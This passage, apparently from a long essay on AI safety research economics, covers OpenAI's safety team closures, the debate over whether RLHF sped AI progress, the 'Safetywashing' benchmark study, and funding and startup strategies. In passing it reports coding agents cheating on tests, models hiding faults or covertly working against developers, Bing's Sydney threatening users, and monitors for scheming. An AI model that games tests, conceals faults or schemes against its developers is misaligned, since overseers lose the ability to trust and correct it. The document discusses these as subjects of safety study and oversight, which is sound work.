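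Kahn's sources were anonymous, partly because OpenAI's exit agreements let it take back shares from former employees who criticised it. Altman said he hadn't known about that clause and that OpenAI had never enforced it. People who are unhappy enough to talk to a reporter may not be typical, and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn. But Leike criticised OpenAI under his own name when he resigned in May 2024, writing that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power.

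Office politics may explain some of the shortage. In November 2023 Sutskever, who sat on OpenAI's board, voted to fire Altman. The staff rebelled, Altman returned, and Sutskever never came back to work. Five of Kahn's sources said the shortage then got worse, and sources also told him that the team had lost the only member with enough influence to argue for its share. However, another source said the team had been short of chips from the beginning. The refused chips could have gone to tuning, to serving ChatGPT's users or to training larger models, and Leike's complaint about products fits all of these. So the episode shows that OpenAI denied chips to research with no commercial payoff, but not that it used them for profitable tuning instead.

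### What became of the work

After Leike's criticism, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, promised more safety work. They wanted to put much more emphasis on testing models under development than on theoretical ways to make future models safe, and they wanted "a very tight feedback loop". This is a sensible way to find faults that show up in tests, but it helps much less with faults that appear only when a model is strong enough to hide them, the kind the Superalignment team worked on.

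Holmes, in *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, defended moving the Superalignment researchers into OpenAI's main research arm, while accepting that critics had good reason to be sceptical. Safety researchers who work beside the people training a model may be able to study it earlier and share their chips. OpenAI's later work offers some support for this. Its study of the "toxic persona" pattern and its work with Apollo Research on covert actions both came out in 2025, after the Superalignment team had closed. Covert action is close to the problem that team existed to solve, so the closure didn't end the work.

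Other OpenAI teams with similar purposes have also been short-lived. In May 2026 Rosie Campbell, a former employee, testified in court that OpenAI told her at the end of 2024 that it was dissolving her AGI Readiness team (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). She also dated the end of Superalignment to that time, but this conflicts with reports from May 2024, which are more likely to be right because they were written at the time. According to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*, the company also broke up a seven-person group that it had created in September 2024 to promote its mission of benefiting all of humanity. Since the group's job was promotion, its end is weak evidence about technical research.

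*OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reports that in July 2026 OpenAI merged safety and research under a new vice-president and its head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, left. The Financial Times then reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assesses whether models could cause a catastrophe, and *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process* (Dent, 2026) repeated the claim. OpenAI denies it and says the team remains, as *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) noted in an update a day later. Outsiders can't settle this, because OpenAI's accounts are private and team names reveal very little about spending.

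In addition to Sutskever and Leike, eight safety researchers named by Fortune (2024), including the co-founder John Schulman, had left OpenAI by August 2024. Leike joined Anthropic and continued working on alignment there. OpenAI loses more than the field does when researchers move to a rival that wants their work.

### When products pay for the chips

Profitable tuning crowds out research on catastrophic misalignment only if the two compete for something scarce, and at the largest companies that is chips, not money. Crowding out should therefore be worst for research that needs many experiments on large models. Agent foundations research needs hardly any chips, so it loses little when product teams use them, though those teams can still offer its mathematicians much higher salaries.

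Revenue from products also pays for chips. At the trial, someone cross-examining Campbell asked whether she understood that developing AI took massive amounts of computing, such as OpenAI got through its deals with Microsoft. The question was fair, because a company can use a smaller share of its computing on hidden failures than a research institute does and still use more in total. Suppose an institute with no products has 10 units of computing and uses 20% of them, or two units, on hidden failures. A company with 500 units that uses only 2% of them would use ten.

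Whether ten units at the company is better depends on how the other 490 are used. If they are used to train models that are harder to control, safety research has to keep up with faster progress, and each experiment on a larger model costs more. The total matters if the aim is to get a particular experiment done, but the share matters more if the aim is to keep safety research level with the systems it studies. I think the second aim is closer to the real problem, but a falling share still doesn't prove that research has suffered.

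### Did RLHF speed everything up?

A method that makes AI systems useful also makes them worth investing in. The best debate about how much this matters was in early 2023, between Paul Christiano, who had defended his early work on RLHF as groundwork for harder problems, and Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion site LessWrong.

Christiano's "wild guess" was that his work on RLHF and early language models at OpenAI sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent while he was doing it. He thought this had brought powerful AI perhaps a few days closer. Habryka was amazed by this estimate. ChatGPT had just become enormously popular, and he thought RLHF was almost the only difference between it and GPT-3. He estimated the effect of ChatGPT at about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities, and attributed most of that to RLHF.

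These figures are much closer than they sound, because one is in days and covers one person's work, while the other is in dollars and covers a whole product. Habryka was counting all spending on AI, which he put at $200 billion to $500 billion for 2023. On that basis $10 billion is an increase of 2% to 5%, which Christiano said he was probably happy to agree with. Christiano estimated that powerful AI would have arrived one to four weeks later if OpenAI had not released ChatGPT. Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks. He thought the extra money would go more directly into the pursuit of AGI than most AI spending does, and he feared a race between Google and Microsoft.

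Christiano's objection to the original figure was partly about accounting. If every important event of the period had an effect of $10 billion, he argued, the effects would add up to far more than the actual variation in investment. Habryka replied with a rough budget. Investment varies by about half from year to year, and perhaps half of that variation comes from products, which makes $50 billion to $125 billion. ChatGPT would then account for 8% to 20% of it, which he found believable for the most successful AI product in years. Christiano also pointed out, in Habryka's favour, that it is variances that add up, and not the effects themselves. If 100 independent events each push investment up or down by $10 billion, the typical total swing is

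$$\sqrt{100 \times 10^2} = 100$$

billion dollars, and not $1,000 billion. There is therefore room for many effects of that size.

The remaining disagreement was mostly about how much of ChatGPT's success came from RLHF. Christiano gave more credit to its free chat interface and to progress the public had not noticed in the underlying model. He thought OpenAI would have had similar success by training the model to imitate good conversations instead. He had seen comparisons between a released OpenAI model that relied on imitation and a later one that used RLHF, and they suggested real but modest differences.

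Habryka answered that RLHF made it far easier to stop a model from saying controversial things, which had caused earlier chatbots to fail. A few weeks later he cited Microsoft's Bing chatbot, nicknamed Sydney, which had insulted and threatened its users. Based on another writer's guess, he believed Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, and he called it economically unviable. Another commenter thought Microsoft had trained it badly, since Sydney repeated itself in ways that older models without RLHF did not. This one case doesn't show whether Sydney failed because it lacked RLHF or because Microsoft trained it badly.

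If RLHF was responsible for half of ChatGPT's effect, the lowest share Habryka allowed, his estimate implies that RLHF brought powerful AI forward by four to eight weeks. If its share was a tenth, which is my illustration and not Christiano's figure, Christiano's estimate for ChatGPT implies less than three days.

### What would have happened anyway

All of these estimates depend on what other people would have done. Christiano was sure that somebody would have developed RLHF once it mattered commercially. He credited ChatGPT to John Schulman's team, and thought Schulman would have developed RLHF or something equally good without Christiano's help. Habryka found this example unconvincing, because Schulman also cared about safety and might have held back if somebody had argued forcefully that RLHF would speed up commercialisation. The only other laboratory with its own RLHF system was Anthropic,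 and many of its staff had come from OpenAI. So there was little independent evidence that companies with no interest in safety would have developed RLHF as quickly.

Habryka also pointed out a tension in the defence. People who worked on RLHF had told him both that it did no harm because it would have happened anyway, and that it did good because their work made a difference. Christiano replied that they did it early, before it was commercially important, so that others could start sooner on what came next.

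That answer works only if early research sped up safety work more than it sped up products. Suppose it gave safety researchers RLHF two years before a company would have invented it. If the language models of the time were too weak to sell, products would have arrived on the same date anyway, and safety researchers gained two years. If the models were already strong enough and lacked only RLHF, the same research also brought products forward. If RLHF was inevitable, both the benefit and the harm of inventing it early were smaller, but we can't infer from that which was larger.

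Christiano's own account of the period both supports and weakens the idea of a gift. He thought RLHF became important to revenue only later, but he also admitted that researchers could do less with the early start than he had hoped. He said the most serious charge against his colleagues was that people motivated by safety had helped to train the language models themselves.

He was also less worried than Habryka about speed. He argued that if companies avoided making models useful, people would underestimate AI's capabilities, and progress would be more abrupt when they found out. He expected most effective safety work to happen on systems close to being dangerous, when researchers could observe reward hacking and deception directly. The coding experiments of 2025 support part of this, since they needed models good enough to cheat. But the argument depends on companies allowing time to study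 such systems before building stronger ones, and the short pauses of 2026 give little reason to be confident that they will.

### Less time for treaties

Andrew Critch thinks progress in alignment research generally, not just in tuning, leads companies to deploy powerful systems sooner, which leaves governments less time to agree on treaties about them. He therefore values most current alignment research chiefly for what it teaches the people who do it.

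Suppose, for example, that a treaty would take eight years to negotiate, and companies would need ten years to make their agents reliable enough for general use. Governments would finish two years before the companies. If alignment research cut the companies' time to six years, the agents would arrive two years before the treaty.

The same research could also speed up the treaty. Critch himself argues that companies can easily dismiss a public demand as impossible when the necessary methods are ten years away, but less easily when the methods exist. If a published method for inspecting agents cut the negotiations from eight years to five, governments would again finish first, by a year. His objection therefore applies more strongly to research that helps a company sell a system than to research that helps an outsider check one.

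The record gives Critch mixed support. Poor alignment did little to hold back sales of coding agents. But it led OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, and better tuning might have put that model on sale in October 2026. Safety testing delayed that release, which is a good reason not to treat alignment research as having a single effect on speed. Critch's mechanism is real, but nobody has shown that it has deprived governments of time they would have used.

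### How a bigger model can look like a safer one

If companies can present ordinary improvements as safety progress, funders and regulators may think that someone is already working on the dangerous problems. To find out whether companies could do this, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested in *Safetywashing* whether standard safety tests, known as benchmarks, measure anything different from general ability.

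They began with 26 chat models and 12 ordinary tests of knowledge, mathematics and reasoning. They put each test on a common scale and looked for the single weighted combination of scores along which the models differed most, a technique called principal component analysis. If $B$ is the table of scores, with a row for each model and a column for each test, and $PC_1$ is the list of weights, then model $i$ has the score

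$$\text{capability}_i = (B \cdot PC_1)_i$$

This one number captured about 71% of the variation between the chat models. The researchers then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the capability ranking and each safety ranking. Full agreement gives 100%, no relationship gives zero, and exactly opposite rankings give −100%. They arranged every safety benchmark so that a higher score meant a safer model.

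| Benchmark | What it tests | Agreement with capability | Agreement with training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | Answers that people would prefer | 78.7% | 79.8% |
| Chatbot Arena | Users' votes between two models | 62.1% | 61.5% |
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday morality | 82.2% | 81.6% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% | 83.1% |
| GPQA | Hard science questions, used in scalable oversight | 77.7% | 77.2% |
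| Discrim-Eval | Equal treatment of different groups | 33.2% | 34.2% |
| Human Jailbreaks | Resisting tricks that people have written | −31.4% | −15.2% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinion | −66.8% | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −87.5% | −91.1% |

For comparison, the average correlation between one ordinary capability test and another was 67.5%. A company could therefore raise its scores for preference, truthfulness or moral knowledge by training a larger model, and announce that its models had become safer. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks had this problem. Sycophancy, however, got worse in more capable models, so relying on scale would have increased it.

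Their clearest example concerns calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. A common measure called the Brier score combines two quantities:

$$\text{Brier} = \mathbb{E}\left[(p_c - c)^2\right] + \mathbb{E}\left[p_c(1 - p_c)\right]$$

Here $c$ is the model's stated confidence, $p_c$ is how often it is right when it states that confidence, and a lower score is better. The first term measures miscalibration, and the second depends on how often the model is right. Suppose one model is right 60% of the time and always states 60% confidence. Its first term is zero and its score is 0.24. Another model is right 90% of the time but always states 99% confidence. It is overconfident, yet it gets a much better score of about 0.098. Across the chat models, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, compared with 20.1% for a measure using only the first term.

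Ren and colleagues describe three ways mislabelling happens. People assume that work by a safety team must be safety work, companies want good publicity, and researchers describe ordinary projects as safety projects to win grants. They name one company, Google DeepMind, which reported results on part of a bias benchmark as a safety measure. That part mostly tracked capability, and the benchmark's designers had meant it as a check on the rest. Ren and colleagues don't count how often any of this happens, or show that a funder moved money because of it.

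The preference results also show less than they seem to. All 26 models had already had some tuning, so the remaining differences between them were mostly in size and training. Scale can't explain why contractors preferred a small InstructGPT model to the far larger GPT-3, so tuning did make models better at following instructions. The 2024 benchmarks were just poor at distinguishing that improvement from the effects of a larger training run.

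Ren and colleagues go too far when they conclude that alignment theory, which tries to derive research problems from imagined catastrophes, is counterproductive. They left out subjects without established benchmarks, including transparency and hidden triggers planted in models, which are close to what alignment theorists worry about most. Research on scalable oversight uses hard questions to test a weak judge of a stronger model. A more capable model will answer more of them, but that doesn't make the experiment worthless.

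Their practical advice is better. If a safety score rises automatically with scale, researchers should work on something that doesn't. Checking whether a score rises with scale would also help anyone reading a company's safety report, although the correlations come from 2024 models and may have changed since.

### Why researchers may drift towards the product

Researchers can move towards commercial problems without anybody ordering them to. When OpenAI dissolved Campbell's team, it offered the members a chance to find other jobs in the company. She saw none that would let her focus on the work she wanted to do, so she left. A colleague who liked the company more, or needed the salary, would probably have stayed and worked on something else.

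In an online discussion about why so many people study interpretability, one participant thought a large share of alignment work at AI companies might exist for commercial reasons and do almost nothing to prevent AI systems from taking control. Some researchers deliberately choose commercially useful topics, because their work will reach the product or because they think it is good for their company to be more powerful. Others drift toward these topics without noticing, because managers give more support to research that helps the product. These researchers come to believe that the well-supported topics must also be the important ones.

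The same person doubted that companies fund interpretability mainly as a commercial bet. They guessed that the direct commercial case accounts for less than half of the funding for alignment staff whose stated aim is preventing a takeover. The rest would come from companies wanting to please employees and recruits who care about safety, and hoping to lower the cost of regulation. Companies with these motives can fund research that has no customers, but they may also favour research that looks impressive over research that would embarrass them.

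A second participant suspected that careers matter more than products. A young researcher who learns interpretability also learns to handle large models, and can later move into an ordinary engineering job with very high pay. Companies know how to judge this work and can fit it into their existing internships, so they sponsor it more readily than stranger kinds of alignment research. Others replied that companies may have no plan to turn safety interns into product engineers, and that the pattern could instead arise because people who already enjoy engineering pick the most engineering-heavy part of alignment.

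They disagreed even about how much freedom company researchers have. One thought ordinary staff at Google DeepMind could still work on more or less what they liked, and another thought this had changed a lot after ChatGPT appeared and DeepMind merged with Google Brain. If the second is right, competition over products has narrowed what safety researchers there can do. Everyone was arguing from personal experience. A study that followed interpretability interns for five years and counted how many ended up building products would show whether the drift is large enough to matter.

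## Should researchers outside the companies work only on what the market ignores?

Researchers at universities and charities have no product shaping their work, so they can choose their problems differently. One popular rule is to leave RLHF to the people who need it for products, and to work on what it will not solve. Any company that sells a chatbot has to train it to do what people want. Safety researchers expect that training to fall short, so they should spend their limited time finding out where it fails and what to do about it.

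The reasoning rests on neglectedness, which is how little work a problem would receive without a given researcher or funder. Someone who joins hundreds of engineers tuning chatbots probably changes little, because a colleague would soon have had the same idea, but a researcher who joins five people on a problem without customers may change the whole field.

Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, rated research problems by importance, neglectedness and tractability (how easy it is to make progress). He gave the top neglectedness rating to teaching models not to seek power, since only a handful of people were working on it. Honesty got the top rating too, but he expected that to change soon because it was easy to interest machine learning researchers in the idea. By mid-2024 the three leading companies had published just three papers on each topic, so even an informed guess about which problems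 will stay neglected can be wrong for a while.

### Adding the chance that anyone uses the work

Neglectedness is only part of what makes a project worth doing. A fuller estimate multiplies four things:

$$\text{value} = \text{importance} \times \text{progress} \times P(\text{firms would not do it in time}) \times P(\text{adoption})$$

Importance is how much a solution would reduce the danger, and progress is how far the researcher's work would advance that solution. The third factor is neglectedness, expressed as a probability. Critch's ratings and the four tests for a commercial payoff can help estimate it. The last factor is the chance that someone who builds or controls powerful AI will use the result.

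Two hypothetical research problems are finding a better way to stop coding agents from cheating (problem A) and designing an AI that is provably safe but slow (problem B).

| | Importance × progress | Chance firms leave it undone | Chance of adoption | Value without adoption | Value with adoption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem A | 10 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Problem B | 3 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 2.4 | 0.48 |

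Without the adoption term, B scores higher than A by 2.4 to 1. With it, A scores higher, even though firms would probably have solved A anyway. The plain rule is incomplete because it favors B without accounting for whether anyone would use the findings.

Small changes in the guesses reverse the result. If B's chance of adoption were 0.4, B would be worth 0.96, more than A. If the chance that firms leave A undone were 0.05, A would be worth 0.45, less than B. Nobody can forecast an industry well enough to tell 0.05 from 0.1, so the formula is more useful for showing what a project's value depends on than for ranking projects.

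The last two factors also tend to work against each other. A firm often ignores a problem because the solution would make its product slower or more expensive, and it will have the same reason to refuse that solution when an outsider offers it for free. But the cost of discovering a method is separate from the cost of using it. If a method costs $50 million to discover and almost nothing to run, firms may all be unwilling to pay for the discovery, since rivals would copy it, yet all of them might use it if a university published it. A method that costs $1 million to discover but doubles the computing bill would be just as neglected, and firms would keep paying that alignment tax only if a law or a customer made them. Outsiders should therefore look for methods that are expensive to discover but add little to a firm's running costs.

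The words "in time" also matter, because if a firm would solve A in three years and dangerous systems arrive in two, A counts as undone. The head of AI safety grants at Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder, says in *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* that transformative AI may arrive within the next few years. Someone who agrees should raise the third factor for almost every problem, including those with customers, and lower the fourth for anything that needs a decade of development.

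### A funder that dropped what companies would do anyway

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a government body that funds speculative research, applies the rule. Its Safeguarded AI programme, the £59 million effort to get mathematical guarantees of safety, has to pursue neglected work. In the programme's thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, Nora Ammann writes that ARIA looks for results that are unlikely without its intervention.

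In 2025 ARIA sought one team to develop the machine learning for its Safeguarded AI programme, with a budget of £18 million, according to DevelopmentAid's *Safeguarded AI Programme* (2025). ARIA dropped the award that November. David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that every leading model of the past year had been more capable than he expected. He now thought many of the skills he had planned to pay for would soon arrive "by default".

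ARIA instead expanded its work on open-source tools for writing software that comes with a proof of correctness. A coding agent can cheat on tests, but a proof has to cover every possible case, and a small trusted program checks it. Dalrymple expects AI companies to want these tools because they need hard new tasks to train their models on. ARIA moved its money to something companies weren't building but would probably use. That was a better choice than the rule of working only on what the market ignores would have suggested by itself. The drawback is that good training tasks also make models more capable.

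The programme also ran into the adoption problem. ARIA had planned to demonstrate AI with numerical safety guarantees in physical systems, as a much less risky way to deploy AI than a general-purpose chatbot. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the plan depended on the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available, which rapid progress had proved false. ARIA cancelled the next phase of that work and turned to cybersecurity, where people already want help.

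### Reasons to work on problems that companies also care about

Research that companies never adopt may protect no one, since a proof that one design is safe doesn't make the other designs they sell any safer. But governments could use such research too. Resolution, a non-profit that started in June 2026, wants either to make alignment more certain or to find the obstacles that make it hard, as it says in *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*. Strong evidence of an obstacle could persuade a government to restrict a dangerous method even if no company liked the result, though that government would have to be firmer than the one behind the White House accord.

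Some problems appear only in the largest models, which outsiders can't train. OpenAI argues in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that it is well placed to do research that needs such models and a lot of computing, and that outsiders are better at conceptual work and at ideas that would still matter if today's methods stopped working. The point about access is sound, though a company has an obvious interest in keeping the study of its products in-house. Resolution plans no large training runs, so it will depend on others for evidence about how the biggest models behave. The fixes that Chen and colleagues found on small models carried over to somewhat larger ones, which suggests that outsiders can still study ordinary faults cheaply.

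The formula can also undervalue work that others build on later, as Christiano hoped they would build on RLHF, because a neglect score for one year doesn't measure that later work. His point about engineering skill is a good reason for young researchers to spend some time on methods that companies use, but a weaker one for experienced engineers, who already have the skill.

Researchers can also apply a popular method to a question that no product team would pursue. Redwood Research, a non-profit laboratory, once tried to push a model's error rate far below what a chatbot needs. The project addressed failures too rare for customers to notice, though on a list of topics it would look like more work on human feedback. Researchers should therefore judge whether work is neglected by the question it addresses, not the method it uses.

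### Looking for alignment windfalls

Another strategy is to search for alignment windfalls, which make systems safer and are also profitable. RLHF is the usual example. Another candidate is factored cognition, splitting a hard task into small steps that people can check individually. Elicit, which sells an AI research assistant, relies on this method. Its customers stake their reputations on the software's answers, so they value answers they can trace. The safety argument is that small, supervised steps make it harder for a model to go wrong unnoticed.

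Companies can choose only among the methods they know about. Startups tend to plan a few months ahead, and a firm that finds a windfall has a reason to keep it secret. An academic who finds one and publishes it could get the industry to use it sooner. In the invented example, an undiscovered windfall might have B's 0.8 chance of being left undone and A's 0.9 chance of adoption. Even with B's modest score of 3 for importance and progress, it would be worth 2.16, more than twice as much as A.

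Outsiders can also create windfalls by changing which research is profitable. If a law required developers to test for hidden aims, a cheap and accurate test would become valuable to all of them.

But a windfall can turn into a tax. If one large model could do a whole literature review as accurately for less money, a rival could undercut Elicit by not splitting the job into steps. Readable reasoning could become a tax in the same way. The strategy also can't address safety problems whose solutions don't help sales. People who look only for windfalls will keep finding problems like models cheating on coding tasks, and will have little reason to study a model that behaves perfectly until it has an opportunity to do harm.

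### The case for safety startups, and against

Some people want to sell safety directly. Mawby and Landes (2026) argue in *AI Safety Needs Startups* that companies can spread safety methods faster than charities can. Both have an interest in this conclusion, since Mawby is building such a company and Landes works for BlueDot, which runs an incubator for founders.

They compare using AI to paying by card. A payment passes through the shop's terminal, a processor, a card network and the banks, so looking for fraud only at the bank would be foolish. A request to an AI application likewise passes through filters, monitoring and other software as well as the model, and a startup could sell a safety check at any of these points. A buyer could approve the purchase without believing in catastrophic misalignment. Once such a product exists, a government can require companies to use it.

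Mawby and Landes also value revenue as a test. A group that lives on grants can work on the wrong problem for years if it keeps persuading its funders, while a startup with the wrong product runs out of money. But sales can show only that customers want something, and a startup that could detect scheming might fail because customers couldn't tell that its product worked.

Mawby and Landes's argument about money has dated quickly. In March 2026 they pointed to a startup that had raised $180 million in one round, about what some of the largest AI safety grantmakers give in a year. In July, Coefficient Giving promised Resolution $160 million, according to Pirate Wires' *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment* (2026), and Resolution says the process took six weeks from the first conversation. Mawby and Landes are still right that a startup can turn to another investor if one loses interest, whereas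 Resolution currently has only one funder.

The post *Why Is No One Trying To Align Profit Incentives With Alignment Research?* suggested businesses in auditing, interpretability and similar services. A commenter thought that the profitable parts of alignment are not the ones that need extra people. One reply suggested that people with technical skills start ordinary AI companies and donate the profits. Another thought that auditing or advising governments would very likely be better.

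One person in the same discussion had spent three months trying to start an interpretability company. Investors thought it was too early, and the would-be founder, who had needed 24 days of full-time work to understand a tiny model that sorted inputs into two groups, more or less agreed. Potential customers thought interpretability would be nice to have, but they could just rerun a language model if it gave them a bad answer. The founder wondered whether the ideal customer would exist before AI did something really bad.

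Interpretability research may now have a customer. In November 2026, after the summer's break-ins, OpenAI agreed to let the interpretability company Goodfire analyse its models during training, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. *AI Safety as a YC Startup* predicts similar demand by comparison with antivirus software, which became a large business once personal computers were common and viruses were hurting their owners. The comparison works only for harms that customers survive, because nobody would be left to buy protection if the first serious failure killed everyone.

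The other worry is that safety companies stop prioritizing safety. A commenter on Mawby and Landes' essay said such companies almost always end up making things worse. Someone replied that Anthropic, which was founded for safety, does now clearly speed up frontier AI, but argued that one strong example doesn't make a pattern and that Anthropic has used its position to argue for limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. In a discussion of *There Should Be More Alignment-Driven Startups*, one commenter had seen several companies fail because their founders' goals conflicted with their duties to investors, and recommended setting up as a public benefit corporation. Anthropic did that, but its directors can still choose how much weight to give safety.

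Startups look like a good way to make methods that already work more likely to be adopted, but they are poorly suited to funding research whose benefit customers cannot check.

### What outside funders pay for

Philanthropic funding for AI safety has grown fast. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical safety, security and bringing new people into the field in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. It expected to pass $1 billion in 2026, with $352 million in August alone. Anthropic spent about $356 million on safety computing in the first half of 2026, by the earlier rough estimate. So one charitable funder is spending on a similar scale to one leading company, though the two totals cover different things.

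Governments give less money, but to more people. Britain's AI Security Institute runs the largest public programme for alignment alone, the Alignment Project, which it describes in *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. It also offers smaller sums through the Challenge Fund, described on its *Grants* page.

| Funder | What the money is for | Amount | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Resolution's alignment research | $108 million, plus $52 million that depends on hiring and computing needs | July 2026 |
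| Coefficient Giving | Redwood Research, which works on controlling untrusted models | Over $70 million across two years | 2026 |
| Coefficient Giving | Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress | $68 million across three years | 2026 |
| Coefficient Giving | An institute to bring leading mathematicians into AI safety | $10 million to start | 2026 |
| AI Security Institute and partners | Alignment Project, 60 research projects | £27 million | February 2026 |
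| AI Security Institute | Challenge Fund, on AI security and misuse | £50,000 to £200,000 a project | From March 2025 |

The public schemes use both halves of the formula. The Challenge Fund asks for research that would not happen without its money. The Alignment Project scored more than 800 applications on several qualities, including "actionability", which is close to the chance of adoption. One of its grants went to the economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris, who study how rules and incentives shape behaviour and will apply this to AI systems, including systems built to forget. That work is unlikely to help any company sell more chatbots. Another grant went to physicists at Stanford who want to make the outcome of training easier to predict. They will also test whether their method makes training faster and models better, which a company would pay for, so the Alignment Project doesn't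 rule out research with commercial value.

Public money can be unreliable. The Alignment Project began in July 2025 with £15 million. In February 2026, when it announced that its total had reached £27 million, it said applications for a second round would open that summer. By August, the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* page said the institute was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026.

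Companies also fund outside researchers. OpenAI contributed $7.5 million, or about £5.6 million, to the Alignment Project and says it has no influence over which projects get funding. At its sales rate in the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI takes in that much in less than two hours. Anthropic and Amazon contributed computing power, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that leading AI companies set up, has given over $5 million to 11 projects, according to its *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. One was Apollo Research's work on monitors that catch scheming agents. These gifts pay for work that companies might not do themselves, but they are tiny compared with the companies' own budgets or Coefficient Giving's.

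More funding may be coming. Resolution hopes for many new donations from the OpenAI Foundation, which holds a stake in the company, and from people who became rich when Anthropic went public. Coefficient Giving says it is already limited mainly by staff time, and that there are more promising projects than people to work on them. If so, money is becoming less scarce than researchers, and a good researcher's choice of problem matters more than a few extra million dollars.

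### Who should pay the inspectors?

Independent evaluation is an awkward case for the rule, because companies already pay for plenty of testing, but they have less reason to pay for a test they might fail. Imagine two testers who charge the same fee, one who finds nine of a model's ten serious faults and one who finds four. A company that wants to repair its model would hire the first, but a company that mainly wants a clean report for its customers or a regulator would do better with the second. This argument from incentives doesn't show that AI companies choose testers this way. But customers would have trouble noticing if they did, since alignment has no agreed standard like those financial auditors follow.

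OpenAI's November 2026 agreements are a serious attempt at something better. Besides Goodfire, they cover Apollo Research, METR and Transluce. ITPro reports that the evaluators can use unreleased models, see source code and training data, and talk to the engineers. Apollo will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice. METR will study OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests. Such access matters, since the only team that failed in Anthropic's hidden-aim experiment lacked it.

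OpenAI linked the work to its commitments under the White House accord, so customers don't deserve much credit for it. The accord is voluntary, and OpenAI chose the evaluators. Evaluators who want to be invited back have a reason to soften their criticism, even if they take no fee.

Public money avoids part of this problem. Mint's *AI oversight* puts the annual budget of Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests leading models before release, at about £66 million, compared with $10 million for its American counterpart. In October 2026 the British government promised the institute another £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. Charities can help too. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood, which Coefficient Giving now funds, helped investigate the Hugging Face attack.

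Even the institute isn't entirely separate from the companies it tests, because OpenAI provided about a fifth of the money for its Alignment Project. That money goes to researchers elsewhere, not to the institute's testers, so the conflict is mild. Access is the harder problem, because a government can pay for excellent inspectors, but they still need the company's permission to see the model unless a law lets them in.
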